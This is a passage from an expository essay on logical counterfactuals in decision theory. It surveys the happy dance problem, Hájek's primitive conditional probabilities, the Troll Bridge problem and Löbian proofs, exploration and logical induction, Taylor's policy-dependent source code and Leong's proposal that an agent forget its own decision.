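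Jessica Taylor, who argues that logical counterfactuals are unnecessary, replied that this fact is harmless. If winning is something the agent perceives, then A's output on the input "win" is an ordinary fact about a program, which one could learn by running the program on that input. Demski accepted that this avoids his objection, but he still took the dance as a sign that the material conditional was the wrong thing to condition on.

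Taylor's answer seems right when the observation is about money or boxes, but less so when it is mathematical, such as a digit of π. It also covers only half of the supposition. If the program returns "no dance" on the input "win", then "A(win) = dance" is a mathematical falsehood, just like "A() = 5", and the agent can condition on it only while unsure what its program returns.

### Conditioning on the act alone

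Taylor also gave a simpler reply to the happy dance problem. By the time the agent considers dancing, it should already have updated on having won. Winning then has probability 1, so "win → dance" is equivalent to "dance", and the agent compares $900 with $1,000 and doesn't dance.

Demski agreed that the difference between the conditional and the act disappears once the agent has updated, but updating abandons the updateless standpoint that the problem was about. An agent that reasons this way takes both boxes when it sees the million, since its observation has settled that the money is there. It also pays the researcher who demands $100 million. Taylor herself said this approach was closer to timeless decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory in which the agent updates on its observations before choosing.

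The agent also can't stay updateless and just condition on the act. It dances only if it wins, so given that it dances, it certainly has the money, and its expected utility is $900. Given that it doesn't dance, its expected utility is $167. The dance looks even more profitable than it did with the material conditional.

| What the agent conditions on | Happy dance | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
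| "observation → act" | dances | takes one box |
| act given observation, with the observation's probability fixed | doesn't dance | takes both |
| A(observation) = act | doesn't dance | takes one box |
| the act, after updating | doesn't dance | takes both |

The material conditional leads the agent to take one box here only because the two problems have the same probabilities. It makes a full box seem more likely through the same mistake that makes the dance seem to bring the money.

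### Conditional probability without division

Choosing a better sentence to condition on doesn't help if that sentence has probability zero. Hájek (2003) argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the problem is defining conditional probability as a ratio. Suppose someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random. If the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. Yet the equator has no area, so the probability of picking a point on it is zero and the ratio is undefined. Similarly, someone who has learned that a die landed on an odd number gives "even" probability zero, but should still give "even" probability 1 conditional on "even".

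Hájek proposes to treat conditional probability as the basic notion and to define the ordinary probability of a statement as its probability given a necessary truth. The ratio remains as a constraint: where both of its terms are defined and the denominator isn't zero, the conditional probability has to equal it. Hájek also mentions choice as a reason for the change. Several philosophers hold that a person can judge what would probably follow from an action without first working out how likely she is to take it. (Hájek himself later defended probabilities for one's own choices.)

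On this view, an agent can be certain that it will take the $10 and still give U() = 5 a probability of 1 given A() = 5, without exploring to keep this probability defined. But the rules of probability don't require this sensible value. They require only that the probability of "A() = 5 and U() = 5" equal the probability of A() = 5 multiplied by the probability of U() = 5 given A() = 5. If A() = 5 has probability zero, both sides are zero whatever the conditional probability is. An agent that is certain that it will take the $5 could equally well believe that the $10 is worth nothing. The sensible values need another source, such as a rule that the agent reads them off the text of U().

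Another difficulty is that Hájek's examples are about things that could happen. He holds that every statement has probability 1 given itself, except a statement that is true in no possible world. If the program returns 10, "A() = 5" is such a statement. Dropping the exception would bring back vacuous truth. If B is impossible, then "C and B" is true in the same worlds as B, namely none, so if B has probability 1 given itself, every C has probability 1 given B. Pruss (2025), in *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional probabilities*, notes that 0 = 1 seems less likely than a random dart hitting the exact centre of a target, though both have probability zero. The agent has to treat its rejected action as possible, like the dart hitting the centre, although the action is mathematically impossible, like 0 = 1.

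One might keep the ratio and give rejected actions an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every positive ordinary number but not zero. The ratio of two infinitesimals can be an ordinary number, so the expected utility might then be defined. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in a framework developed by Paul Christiano, a probabilistic chicken rule may do no more than give rejected actions such probabilities. Hájek objects that nobody can specify which infinitesimal such a probability is.

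Basic conditional probabilities don't solve the happy dance problem as Demski posed it. "Win → dance" and "win → no dance" both have positive probability there, so the ratio is defined. Under Hájek's constraint, basic conditional probabilities must equal that ratio, so they give the same misleading answers. They would help an agent that is certain it will dance if it wins, since it could still judge that winning without dancing is worth $1,000. The agent would also need one of the other repairs to keep this judgment from changing its chance of winning.

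Demski nevertheless thinks that an agent that treats conditional probabilities as basic could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and a harder one called Troll Bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he looks for a solution in which the agent still assigns probability zero to any statement it has refuted. The agent would then have to keep its beliefs about what would follow from that statement after refuting it, which ordinary conditional probabilities don't allow.

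## Troll Bridge: a wrong implication whose antecedent cannot be refuted

If an agent takes the $10 after long deliberation, PA proves both "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 5 → U() = 0". The first can be proved from the text of U() alone. Proving the second requires showing that the agent doesn't take the $5, which means following its deliberation. At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that b is a genuine consequence of supposing a, rather than a spurious one, if the shortest proof of "a → b" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "a → not b".

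Garrabrant left the conjecture informal. "Much shorter" might mean half as long, and nobody has a definition of a genuine consequence, so people can test the conjecture only on cases where they agree about what would have happened. Most participants thought the conjecture couldn't be right, but they failed to find a counterexample and nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

The conjecture handles the two bills correctly. Any proof of "A() = 5 → U() ≠ 5", combined with the short proof of "A() = 5 → U() = 5", proves A() ≠ 5, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest proof of A() ≠ 5. That shortest proof is long if the agent deliberates for a long time, and it doesn't exist if the agent follows the chicken rule with an oracle. The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would have got $5 by taking the $5. If we change the last line of U() to "if A() = 5, return 0", the conjecture implies that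 the agent would have got nothing, although the material conditionals about the $5 are true of both programs. The conjecture doesn't settle what would have happened if a program that just returns 10 had returned 5, because refuting A() = 5 is then about as easy as reading U().

When PA can't refute an action, the rival implication has no proof, and everything the action provably implies counts as a genuine consequence. Fallenstein's definition of logical third-person counterfactuals has the same result in these cases.

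### The bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a case where this verdict seems wrong, and describes it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Abram Demski retells it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to get across a river. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", for example because its logic is unsound. The agent can also stay off the bridge and go through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being on the bridge when it explodes. In the simplest version, the troll checks whether PA is consistent:

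```
U():
    if A() = cross:
        if PA is inconsistent, return -10
        otherwise, return 10
    otherwise, return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", return cross
    otherwise, return stay
```

This is Eisenstat's agent with the actions renamed. Demski's agent compares all the utilities it can prove, as modal UDT does, but the simpler program is enough here. Staying provably yields utility 0, so an agent that can't prove that crossing yields 10 has no reason to search further.

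Eisenstat's original payoffs were 10 for crossing safely, 0 for crossing if PA is inconsistent, and 5 for the other action. Subtracting 5 from each and doubling the result gives 10, −10 and 0, so the two problems differ only in the scale of utility.

If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, a program that always crosses gets 10. But PA proves that this agent would be blown up. Let C be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10". The following argument derives C from its own provability:

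1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", so PA proves this as well.
3. PA therefore proves two different utilities for crossing, and so it proves A() ≠ cross.
4. PA can also verify that the proof in step 2 exists. From the text of A(), it follows that the agent crosses, so PA proves A() = cross.
5. By steps 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.

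So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can carry out this whole argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

A reader of Demski's post noticed that his version applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses. That isn't valid in general, because a sentence that follows from its own provability under some assumption need not follow from the assumption alone. The steps above avoid the problem because the assumption that the agent crosses is already part of C. Eisenstat's own proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead. He shows that adding "the agent crosses and U() is not the bad payoff" to PA gives a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

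In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that the $10 is worth nothing because it can prove that the agent doesn't take it. In Troll Bridge, PA can't prove that the agent stays. If it could, it would also prove "A() = cross → U() = 10" vacuously, the agent would cross, and PA would have proved a falsehood. There are models of PA in which the agent crosses, and in all of them PA is "inconsistent" and the bridge explodes. In reality, PA has no proof that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays and gets 0.

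The implication "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes" therefore has a short proof, and the rival implication has none. Garrabrant's conjecture then implies that the bridge would have exploded if the agent had crossed. The troll blows it up only if PA is inconsistent, so the conjecture also implies that arithmetic would have been inconsistent in that case. Eisenstat finds both results hard to believe and would expect PA to stay consistent and the agent to get the good payoff. He says that even someone unsure about this should be surprised if a notion of counterfactual gives the less intuitive answer with certainty.

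Eisenstat also considers an agent that searches only proofs up to some length. PA can run this agent and so prove that it stays, which also proves the rival implication, that crossing pays 10. That proof has to be long, because if there were a short proof that the agent stays, the agent would find a proof that crossing pays 10, and it would cross. The proof that crossing leads to an explosion remains rather short however far the agent searches, so the conjecture still gives the wrong answer, even though both implications have proofs.

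Fallenstein pointed out a second counterexample, a $10 bill that is worth nothing if the agent provably refuses it. There too, PA proves a bad payoff for an action that it can't prove the agent won't take. But that payoff depends on a statement about the agent's own choice, whereas the troll checks a fact about arithmetic that has no obvious connection with crossing the bridge.

### From the action back to the proof search

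Eisenstat locates the mistake in the step from "the agent crosses" to "its proof search succeeded". The step is logically valid, since the agent is programmed to cross only after a successful search, but it reasons from an effect to its cause. When we ask what would have happened if the agent had crossed, we don't normally mean to change what led up to its choice.

Causal decision theory can prevent this in a Bayesian network by cutting the arrows into the action. If we draw the bridge problem this way, the consistency of PA affects the outcome of the proof search, and the search affects the action. The payoff depends on the action and on whether PA is consistent. If we cut the arrow from the search to the action and set the action to "cross", PA stays consistent and the agent gets 10. Eisenstat says his example requires this kind of reasoning, for which logic has no good analogue yet.

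One of Demski's readers suggested adding a causal ordering to logic. The agent would then accept a proof about an action's utility only if the proof never went backwards in this ordering. It is hard to decide what the ordering should be. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's action doesn't cause the prediction, so to conclude that taking one box goes with a full second box, the agent has to reason back from its action to its program's output, and from there to the predictor's forecast. A rule that forbids every backward step therefore recommends taking both boxes. A useful rule would allow the step back to the program's output but not from there to the consistency of PA, and someone would have to justify stopping there.

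Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", comparing it to the case of a gene that causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking is evidence of the gene, and the agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent. In both cases, the supposed defect makes the action more likely and also causes the harm. Demski argues that a proof-searching agent resembles an evidential one because it treats its action like an observation. It adds the action to what it knows and works out what follows.

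### Proofs from inconsistent premises

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the idea behind Garrabrant's conjecture by adding premises to "A() = cross" before asking what PA proves. The added premises are the facts that ought to stay fixed, such as the consistency of PA. Together the premises contradict each other, because PA proves that the agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent. Every sentence then has a proof, so the proposal compares proof lengths. It gives a sentence a value near 1 if its shortest proof is much shorter than that of its negation, and near 0 if it is much longer.

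This gives the expected answer for the bridge. Given "A() = cross" and "PA is consistent", a payoff of 10 follows directly from the text of U(). A proof that the payoff is −10 is longer because it has to use an incompleteness theorem. The revised conjecture was that, with enough true axioms of this kind added, such values identify the right counterfactuals for agents and universes written in provability logic. It was meant for judging agents from the outside, and the post doesn't claim that an agent could use these values to choose.

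The values also match some intuitions about mathematics. If Fermat's Last Theorem has only long proofs, a mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if it were false before reaching a contradiction. A supposition with a very short refutation allows little such reasoning, and all the values stay well away from 0 and 1. But proof lengths don't explain how mathematicians reasoned mostly sensibly in naive set theory, whose axioms lead to a contradiction in a few lines, before Bertrand Russell found his paradox.

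According to an update to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to the revised conjecture as well. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof lengths into a variant of logical induction. It replaces probability distributions with a more general kind of valuation, so that questions about impossible worlds have well-defined answers.

### An agent that could take a risk

An agent that acts only on proofs can't weigh a small risk against a large gain, so it may seem natural that it avoids the bridge. An agent with probabilities should do better. If it thinks its logic is almost certainly consistent, it should apparently cross. Demski describes a version of the problem in which such an agent still stays:

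```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0, return cross
    if P(stay) = 0, return stay
    otherwise, return the action with the higher expected utility
    (in a tie, return stay)
```

The first two lines are the chicken rule for probabilities, and they also keep the agent from dividing by zero. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first line makes the agent cross. Demski assumes that the agent's probabilities respect logic, meaning it assigns probability zero to anything its proof system refutes. The system must also be able to reason about these probabilities.

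Suppose the proof system proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses. If P(cross) were above zero, the expected utility of crossing would be −10 and the agent would prefer to stay. P(cross) must therefore have been zero, which means the agent crossed because of the first line and the troll blew up the bridge. So if the system proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the system proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent stays.

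The size of the danger makes no difference. Suppose an explosion has a utility of only −0.000001 and the agent is 99 per cent sure of its own logic. If it could apply that confidence to the bridge, it would value crossing at about 9.9. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, because it gives probability to crossing only in cases where the first line of its program made it cross. Demski regards this as an outright mistake. In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule stops the agent from proving a conditional that conflicts with the sensible one, but here the troll punishes the agent for crossing because of that rule.

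The proof still works if the agent crosses in a tie instead of staying, as long as the troll punishes that as well. The assumption about logic matters more than the tie-breaking rule. A real agent knows only the proofs it has found, but Demski claims that it is enough for the agent to respect those proofs and eventually find this one.

One reader questioned this step. If "provable" means provable by someone with unlimited time, there may be a proof that crossing is bad that the agent hasn't seen, and the agent may cross for a good reason. If "provable" means that the agent's own limited search finds a proof, Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply, because the search finds only finitely many theorems. Demski replied that there are versions of Löb's theorem for limited searches. These need further assumptions, since a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof.

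Löb's theorem does cause less trouble for probabilistic agents in some other problems. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time. The theorem was a serious obstacle to earlier work on agents that had to prove their actions met some standard. The paper notes Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and it sketches positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

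### Crossing to see what happens

An agent that faces the bridge repeatedly could sometimes cross at random and learn that it is safe. But random exploration is another reason to cross that has nothing to do with crossing being a good idea, so the troll for this agent blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. Demski sees exploration as a close relative of the chicken rule, which takes an action if its probability is zero. A small change gives a rule that takes an action if its probability is below some small threshold, and another small change gives exploration, which takes an action at random with a small probability.

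The Löbian argument is then much the same as before. If the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, it crosses only when it explores or when P(cross) = 0, and in both cases the troll blows up the bridge. An agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. Demski states this result without proving it.

*Passing Troll Bridge* examines the claim about logical induction in detail. A safe crossing has utility 1, staying has 0.5 and an explosion has 0. An agent probably ends up staying if it uses a version of logical induction that assigns probability 1 to a sentence as soon as it is proved. An agent using the standard version seems able to end up staying too. Once a sentence has a proof, a trader in the inductor's market can bet on it without limit, because no possible outcome would make the bet lose.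 If the proved sentence is that crossing is bad, such a trader can overwhelm everyone who bets that crossing is good. The agent would then believe that crossing is bad and stay, which is the step Löb's theorem needs.

The post proposes limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, even after a proof. A trader with enough money, called the enforcer, buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. It spends more as the price drops, which keeps the value of crossing above 0.505, so the agent crosses. The other traders can't stop this with a single huge bet, and they lose money on average by betting against crossings that mostly succeed.

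This solution requires the designer to include a rich enough enforcer from the start. It also requires that proofs about past rounds not reveal explosions sooner than safe crossings, or the enforcer could lose its money before the good results arrive. The argument assumes, without proof, that a gambler with bad odds will very probably never catch up with a much richer opponent. The post calls the construction "horribly hacky" and says a real solution should not need exploration.

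Ordinary reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards without proving anything, don't face the same problem. If the troll punishes exploration, a learner that starts out pessimistic may never discover that the bridge is safe, but one that starts out optimistic crosses and keeps crossing. In Demski's logical versions, the agent stays off the bridge whatever it believed at the start. A troll that also blew up the bridge under anyone without a record of safe crossings would make every learner fail. But then nobody could build up such a record, so the bridge would explode every time and staying off it would be reasonable.

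### Is it wrong to stay?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* saw nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge explodes. This is sound for an agent that acts on proofs. Demski agrees that such an agent should not cross, since a system can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. He objects only to the agent's certainty about what would have happened if it had crossed. It has no evidence that PA is inconsistent, so it should be unsure whether the bridge would hold.

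Another reader distinguished the agent's point of view from an observer's. An observer who knows the agent's program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent shouldn't reason this way while deciding, because it needs to know what its choice would bring about. Demski agrees. The distinction also explains why the implication can be true and still be a poor guide to action, like Zack's note that Pete will win if he plays.

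Demski illustrates the mistake with chess. A player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and that she should therefore play something else. The reader replied that such reasoning can be sensible, since someone whose skill varies from day to day might well avoid a promising line if its first move is typical of her bad days. Demski conceded this but still rejects a circular version, in which the move looks foolish only because she would play badly after it, and she would play badly only because the move is foolish.

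It is less clear whether the agent's reasoning is circular in this way. The agent that needs proofs has an independent reason to think crossing would be foolish, because it knows that it can't prove the bridge safe. Demski admits that this agent's reasoning may be sensible. The agent that uses probabilities has no such independent reason, since it could cross as a calculated risk and rules this out only because of the Löbian proof.

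Another complaint is that the agent behaves as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking onto a bridge. Demski says his verdict on the proof-based agent depends almost entirely on whether this is unreasonable. One of the readers who defended the agent imagined someone who jumps off a roof if and only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise. Jumping would show that his reasoning is defective, but it wouldn't make it defective. On this view, the agent draws a conclusion about its logic without claiming to control it.

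The other defence accepts that the agent controls whether PA is consistent, but says that everything else does too. If a ball both stopped and kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so the consistency of PA depends on the ball as well. We find this silly because we take for granted that our logic is consistent, which an agent using PA can't do. Demski replied that the agent can prove that the ball won't both stop and keep rolling, even though it can't prove that PA is consistent. His objections are that the agent is certain of the explosion only because it would accept the proof, and that it does badly as a result. He doesn't find it absurd in itself that an action might affect the consistency of PA.

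The complaint about control also doesn't apply to every version of the argument. One reader pointed out that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski thought the argument would work again if the troll also blew up the bridge when the agent crossed by default, though he hadn't checked the proof in detail. The agent then no longer seems to control arithmetic, but it still avoids the bridge because crossing would show that it had crossed for a bad reason.

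Demski doesn't expect cases like Troll Bridge to come up often. He uses it to test theories of counterfactuals, because real situations are usually too complicated to show what a theory recommends. He also allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, in which case agents will remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

The charge of unfairness fits some versions better than others. When the troll checks whether the agent crossed because of the chicken rule, it rewards or punishes the agent's reasons. In the version with PA, the troll only checks whether PA is consistent, and anyone who crosses gets the same payoff. PA can prove this, so the problem is "provably extensional" and Fallenstein's optimality theorem applies. If modal UDT searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", it proves that crossing yields 10, and crosses. But if the troll checks the consistency of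 this stronger system instead, that agent won't cross either.

### Counterfactuals that may disagree with proofs

One reader proposed that the agent should avoid the Löbian proof by ceasing to think about the bridge before it finds the proof, or by erasing the thought afterwards. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. An agent that returned to an earlier state of mind would also need an instruction not to repeat the same reasoning, and it might work out from that instruction what it had forgotten.

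The argument may also fail if the agent keeps some doubt about statements it has proved, but *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls this fix unprincipled. An agent normally improves its beliefs by bringing them closer to what it can prove, but here doing so would lead it to a worse choice. Demski wants an agent that fully accepts proofs and crosses anyway.

He learned from Eisenstat to think of counterfactuals as subjective, like probabilities. The axioms of probability exclude some combinations of beliefs, but they don't determine how likely rain is tomorrow. Similarly, a theory of counterfactuals need not determine what would happen if the agent crossed. It could start with a basic conditional and only a few rules. One such rule is that if B would be followed by A, and B happens, then A happens. The agent can test such a conditional by making B true.

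An agent of this kind could prove that crossing implies an explosion and still expect 10 from crossing, because its counterfactual expectations don't have to follow provable implications. This blocks the Löbian argument. In the original argument, the agent crosses after such a proof only for a reason the troll punishes. Now it might cross because it expects a good result, in which case the troll leaves the bridge alone. So "if it is provable that crossing is bad, crossing is bad" no longer follows, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent then never finds a proof that crossing is bad, so the disagreement between its expectations and its proofs never arises.

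One could design a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason like an evidential decision theorist. Evidential decision theorists don't cross, so nobody could cross safely, and the agent would no longer seem to be missing an easy gain.

Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should agree with its conditional ones in real situations, because otherwise someone can offer it a series of bets on which it is sure to lose. The two should differ only inside a supposition such as "suppose it were provable that crossing is bad". For the bridge, both expectations can be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. But he has no general rule that produces this agreement without forcing the agent to follow provable implications, which would bring back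 the problem.

Experience alone may not produce it either. Demski considers a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, where the small box holds $1 and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box. Suppose the agent believes that its choice can't affect what is in the boxes. It takes only the big box as an experiment and finds $10. It concludes that it would have had $11 if it had taken both, and nothing it observes will correct this, because it only sees the result of the choice it made. An agent that correctly believes that taking both boxes goes with getting $1 can't profit from betting against the mistaken agent.

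Demski prefers to repair this with bets that are cancelled if their condition turns out false. A bet on what happens if the agent takes both boxes would be refunded when it takes one, so mistaken beliefs about rejected actions could no longer win money that way. The price of such a bet would need to be free to differ from the probability implied by what the agent can prove. If the agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, the usual ratio for conditional probability gives a safe crossing probability zero given that the agent crosses, even if crossing has positive probability. Hájek keeps the ratio as a constraint when the condition has positive probability, but Demski's proposal would drop it there as well. Demski has not constructed bets that work this way.

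## The robot that has read its own source code: answers that drop the literal question

Jessica Taylor argued in 2020 that decision theorists should stop looking for a theory of logical counterfactuals. Such a theory seems necessary to solve a puzzle about an agent that studies physics and learns that it is a robot with source code A. The robot must choose between actions X and Y, believes it can take either, and takes X. Later it simulates A on the observations it had made up to the moment of choice, and the simulation returns X.

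The robot remembers thinking that it could have taken Y, and it wants to stay consistent with that belief. If it could have taken Y, there is a possible world, with the same laws of physics, in which it does. The robot in that world has made the same observations, including that its source code is A. So in that world A returns Y on an input for which it actually returns X.

Taylor thinks that nobody has given a good account of such a world, and that in a sense nobody could. Anyone who describes it can work through A's source code within the description and get X. The description also says that A returns Y, so it contains a contradiction, from which everything follows. People can reason about the world only until they reach the contradiction, and they reach it sooner with more computing power.

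One reader replied that people think about hypothetical cases all the time by keeping them apart from their beliefs about the real world. Taylor answered that this doesn't help, because the contradiction needs no fact from outside: the output of A follows from its text. The reader then pointed out that nobody has to imagine a hypothetical case in full detail. That seems true of people, but what they conclude then depends on where they stop calculating. (Philosophers who accept impossible worlds could also reject Taylor's argument, since they deny that everything deducible from what is true in such a world is true there too.)

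### No fact about the other choice

Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so both are possible as far as it can tell. It can use material conditionals to work out what must follow from taking X and from taking Y, then take the action with the better guaranteed outcome. Bob and the proof-searching agents already choose in roughly this way, and a nonrealist adds that their conditionals are nothing more than material conditionals.

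These conditionals stop being informative once the robot has simulated A, because every material conditional that begins "I take Y" is then vacuously true for it. Suppose a second robot with a faster computer simulates A before the first robot has chosen. For the second robot, "if the first takes Y, it gets a million dollars" and "if the first takes Y, it gets nothing" are both true from the start, so it can't use them to judge whether taking X is a mistake. Taylor calls this a kind of relativism and says it makes "global accounting" difficult, because agents who know different things can't easily evaluate each other's choices. Fallenstein's third-person counterfactuals were meant for such evaluations.

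Only the robot that knows less can still compare X and Y. This counts against one reader's view that the relativism is harmless because whoever knows more is more nearly right, though that principle would settle a dispute about what the first robot is going to do.

Nonrealism also fits most naturally with timeless decision theory, where an agent updates on its observations before it chooses. Such an agent is inconsistent over time in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would pay on tails. Before the toss, the agent prefers to pay if the coin lands tails, but after seeing tails it refuses, because it knows that it won't get the larger sum.

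Spurious conditionals also remain a danger, because the agent may become sure of its action before taking it. Taylor thinks a nonrealist probably needs the chicken rule, and accepts that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

### Reading different code

Taylor's second alternative, policy-dependent source code, is that the robot would not have read A if it had taken Y. A policy specifies what to do after each possible series of observations, and source code is a text that implements a policy. One text can't implement two policies, so if the robot had taken Y, its policy and therefore its code would have been different, and it would have read something else, say B.

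For example, suppose there are only two programs. Program A takes X and program B takes Y, whatever they observe. A robot whose policy is to take Y must be running B, so it finds B when it reads its code. No robot reads A and then takes Y. The robot that took X can describe the alternative without contradiction as one in which it read B and took Y. On this view, its mistake was to ask what would have happened if it had read A and taken Y anyway.

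The proposal drops the common assumption that what an agent observes depends only on what it did earlier. Instead, what the robot reads in the morning depends on what it would do in the afternoon. If it had read B, its programmers would have written B, so something about them would also have been different. Taylor traces these differences back to different initial conditions, random events or even laws of physics. Demski suspected that this only moves the contradictions further back, for instance to a conflict between the new code and the way the programmers wrote it. Taylor replied that a different history, unlike a false calculation, doesn't have to be incoherent.

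One reader compared the robot's code to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and Taylor agreed they are very similar. Learning "my source code is A" is like learning "the predictor always expects me to do what A does". An agent that compares policies in Newcomb's problem imagines a different prediction for each policy, and the robot similarly imagines different code.

If this works, someone who knows exactly what the robot does can still compare its policy with others, which solves the problem of global accounting. It also makes spurious proofs harmless. A proof that A takes the $5 is only about robots with code A. When the robot supposes that it takes the $10, it supposes that it has other code, so the proof doesn't stop it from working out what the $10 is worth. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary.

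Many programs take Y where A takes X, and Taylor concedes that her proposal doesn't specify which of them the agent should suppose it is running. She says the choice makes no difference in most decision problems. It may make a difference at Troll Bridge, because a program that crosses only because someone inserted a special case is crossing for a dumb reason.

### Exceptions in richer worlds

Demski's main objection is that the worlds Taylor's robot imagines may be too unlike its own. Suppose the robot faces the same choice repeatedly, and the left path always yields $10 and the right path $5. It has learned this and goes left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine code that goes right despite all that experience. Perhaps such code exists mainly in worlds where this series of choices hardly ever comes up, and where the right path most likely pays $100. The robot would then go right and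 get $5.

Taylor replied that a logical counterfactual is no less strange here, because it supposes that a program known to pick the best option picks the worse one. If the robot intends to go right on the hundredth turn, it should expect to learn that its code is not purely an optimiser's.

Demski turned such exceptions into a more worrying example. For each number N, imagine a robot that normally chooses the best path, but whose code makes it go right if it has taken at least N turns and gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose one in ten of these robots lives in a world far richer than ours. Then we can expect to find one in a rich world by about N = 10.

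An ordinary robot may go left so often that its share of right turns drops to a tenth. The exceptional robot with N = 10 would then go right. If the ordinary robot goes left, it proves that it isn't that lucky robot, whereas going right leaves the possibility open. So it goes right until its share of right turns is above a tenth again. It never learns to go left more than about 90 per cent of the time, which costs it about 50 cents per choice on average. Demski admitted that he was guessing how such an agent would reason, because Taylor hadn't specified a decision procedure.

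In reply, Taylor distinguished the utility function a robot believes it has from the one its behaviour fits. Supposing that the robot goes right means supposing either that going right is best by the utility function it believes it has, that it maximises some other utility function, or that it doesn't maximise anything. A logical counterfactual supposes the first, which Taylor finds by far the weirdest. She granted that the others may also be weird in a harmful way. Each odd choice is evidence about the process that built the robot, much as smoking is evidence of the gene in the smoking example.

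Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange, but still expected it to fail in his example. His objection still seems to hold, because Taylor explained why a world with different code is easier to imagine than a false calculation, but not why riches in that world should count in favour of going right in this one. She later said that policy-dependent source code worked less well than she had thought.

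### Changing one line of the program

A reader of Taylor's post suggested that in the world where the robot takes Y, it runs A′, which is the same as A except that it returns Y in this situation. The reader took the idea from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose causal graphs many decision theorists use. Taylor accepted it as a form of policy-dependent source code in which the code changes as little as possible.

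With A′, the distant worlds in Demski's example no longer matter, provided that the rest of the world stays the same. Another reader objected that it can't all stay the same, because if something caused the robot to have code A, that process must have been different for it to have A′. We can either trace the change back to the programmers, as Taylor does, or let A′ appear without a cause.

Supposing a different action without a cause for it creates problems even in an ordinary causal counterfactual, where we keep the past fixed and change only the action. Taylor illustrated this with a demon that destroys the universe if anything violates the laws of physics. The demon should make no difference to anyone's decisions, because nothing ever violates those laws. But if we suppose that a deterministic agent with an unchanged past does something else, the laws have been broken, so the demon destroys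 the universe.

Whoever makes the small change from A to A′ must also make it in every other program that depends on A. Otherwise, a predictor that still simulates A will predict X for a robot that now runs A′. This requires finding the copies of A, which the proof-searching agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Forgetting what one will do

To ask whether the floor would have stayed dry if a vase had not broken, we could add "the vase is not broken" to everything we know and try to keep the contradiction from spreading. Or we could first delete "the vase is broken" and whatever implies it. Chris Leong proposes the second method for decisions in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). Strictly speaking, he says, it makes no sense to ask what the world would be like if f(x) were b when f(x) is really a. He would instead erase enough information to leave several consistent possibilities,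 and then compare those.

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million can infer that it will take one box, so only one action is consistent with what it knows. Leong therefore erases the agent's decision, and with it the fact that the box is full, since that fact reveals the decision. This leaves two possibilities. The agent either sees the million and takes one box, or sees an empty box and takes both. Taking one box is better because the agent gets $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

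Leong acknowledges a problem with having the predictor forecast what a two-boxer would do on seeing the million, since no two-boxer can ever see it. He has the predictor run the agent's program on an input that represents this impossible situation. The program returns an output even though the situation never arises.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows it maximises money can only take the $10. Leong has it forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Every value of p is consistent with what the agent still knows, and its expected payoff, 5p + 10(1 − p), is highest when p is 0. This avoids spurious proofs, and the agent never has to take the $5 as an experiment. Leong thinks the chicken rule and similar devices are tricks for making an agent act as though it had forgotten its own decision.

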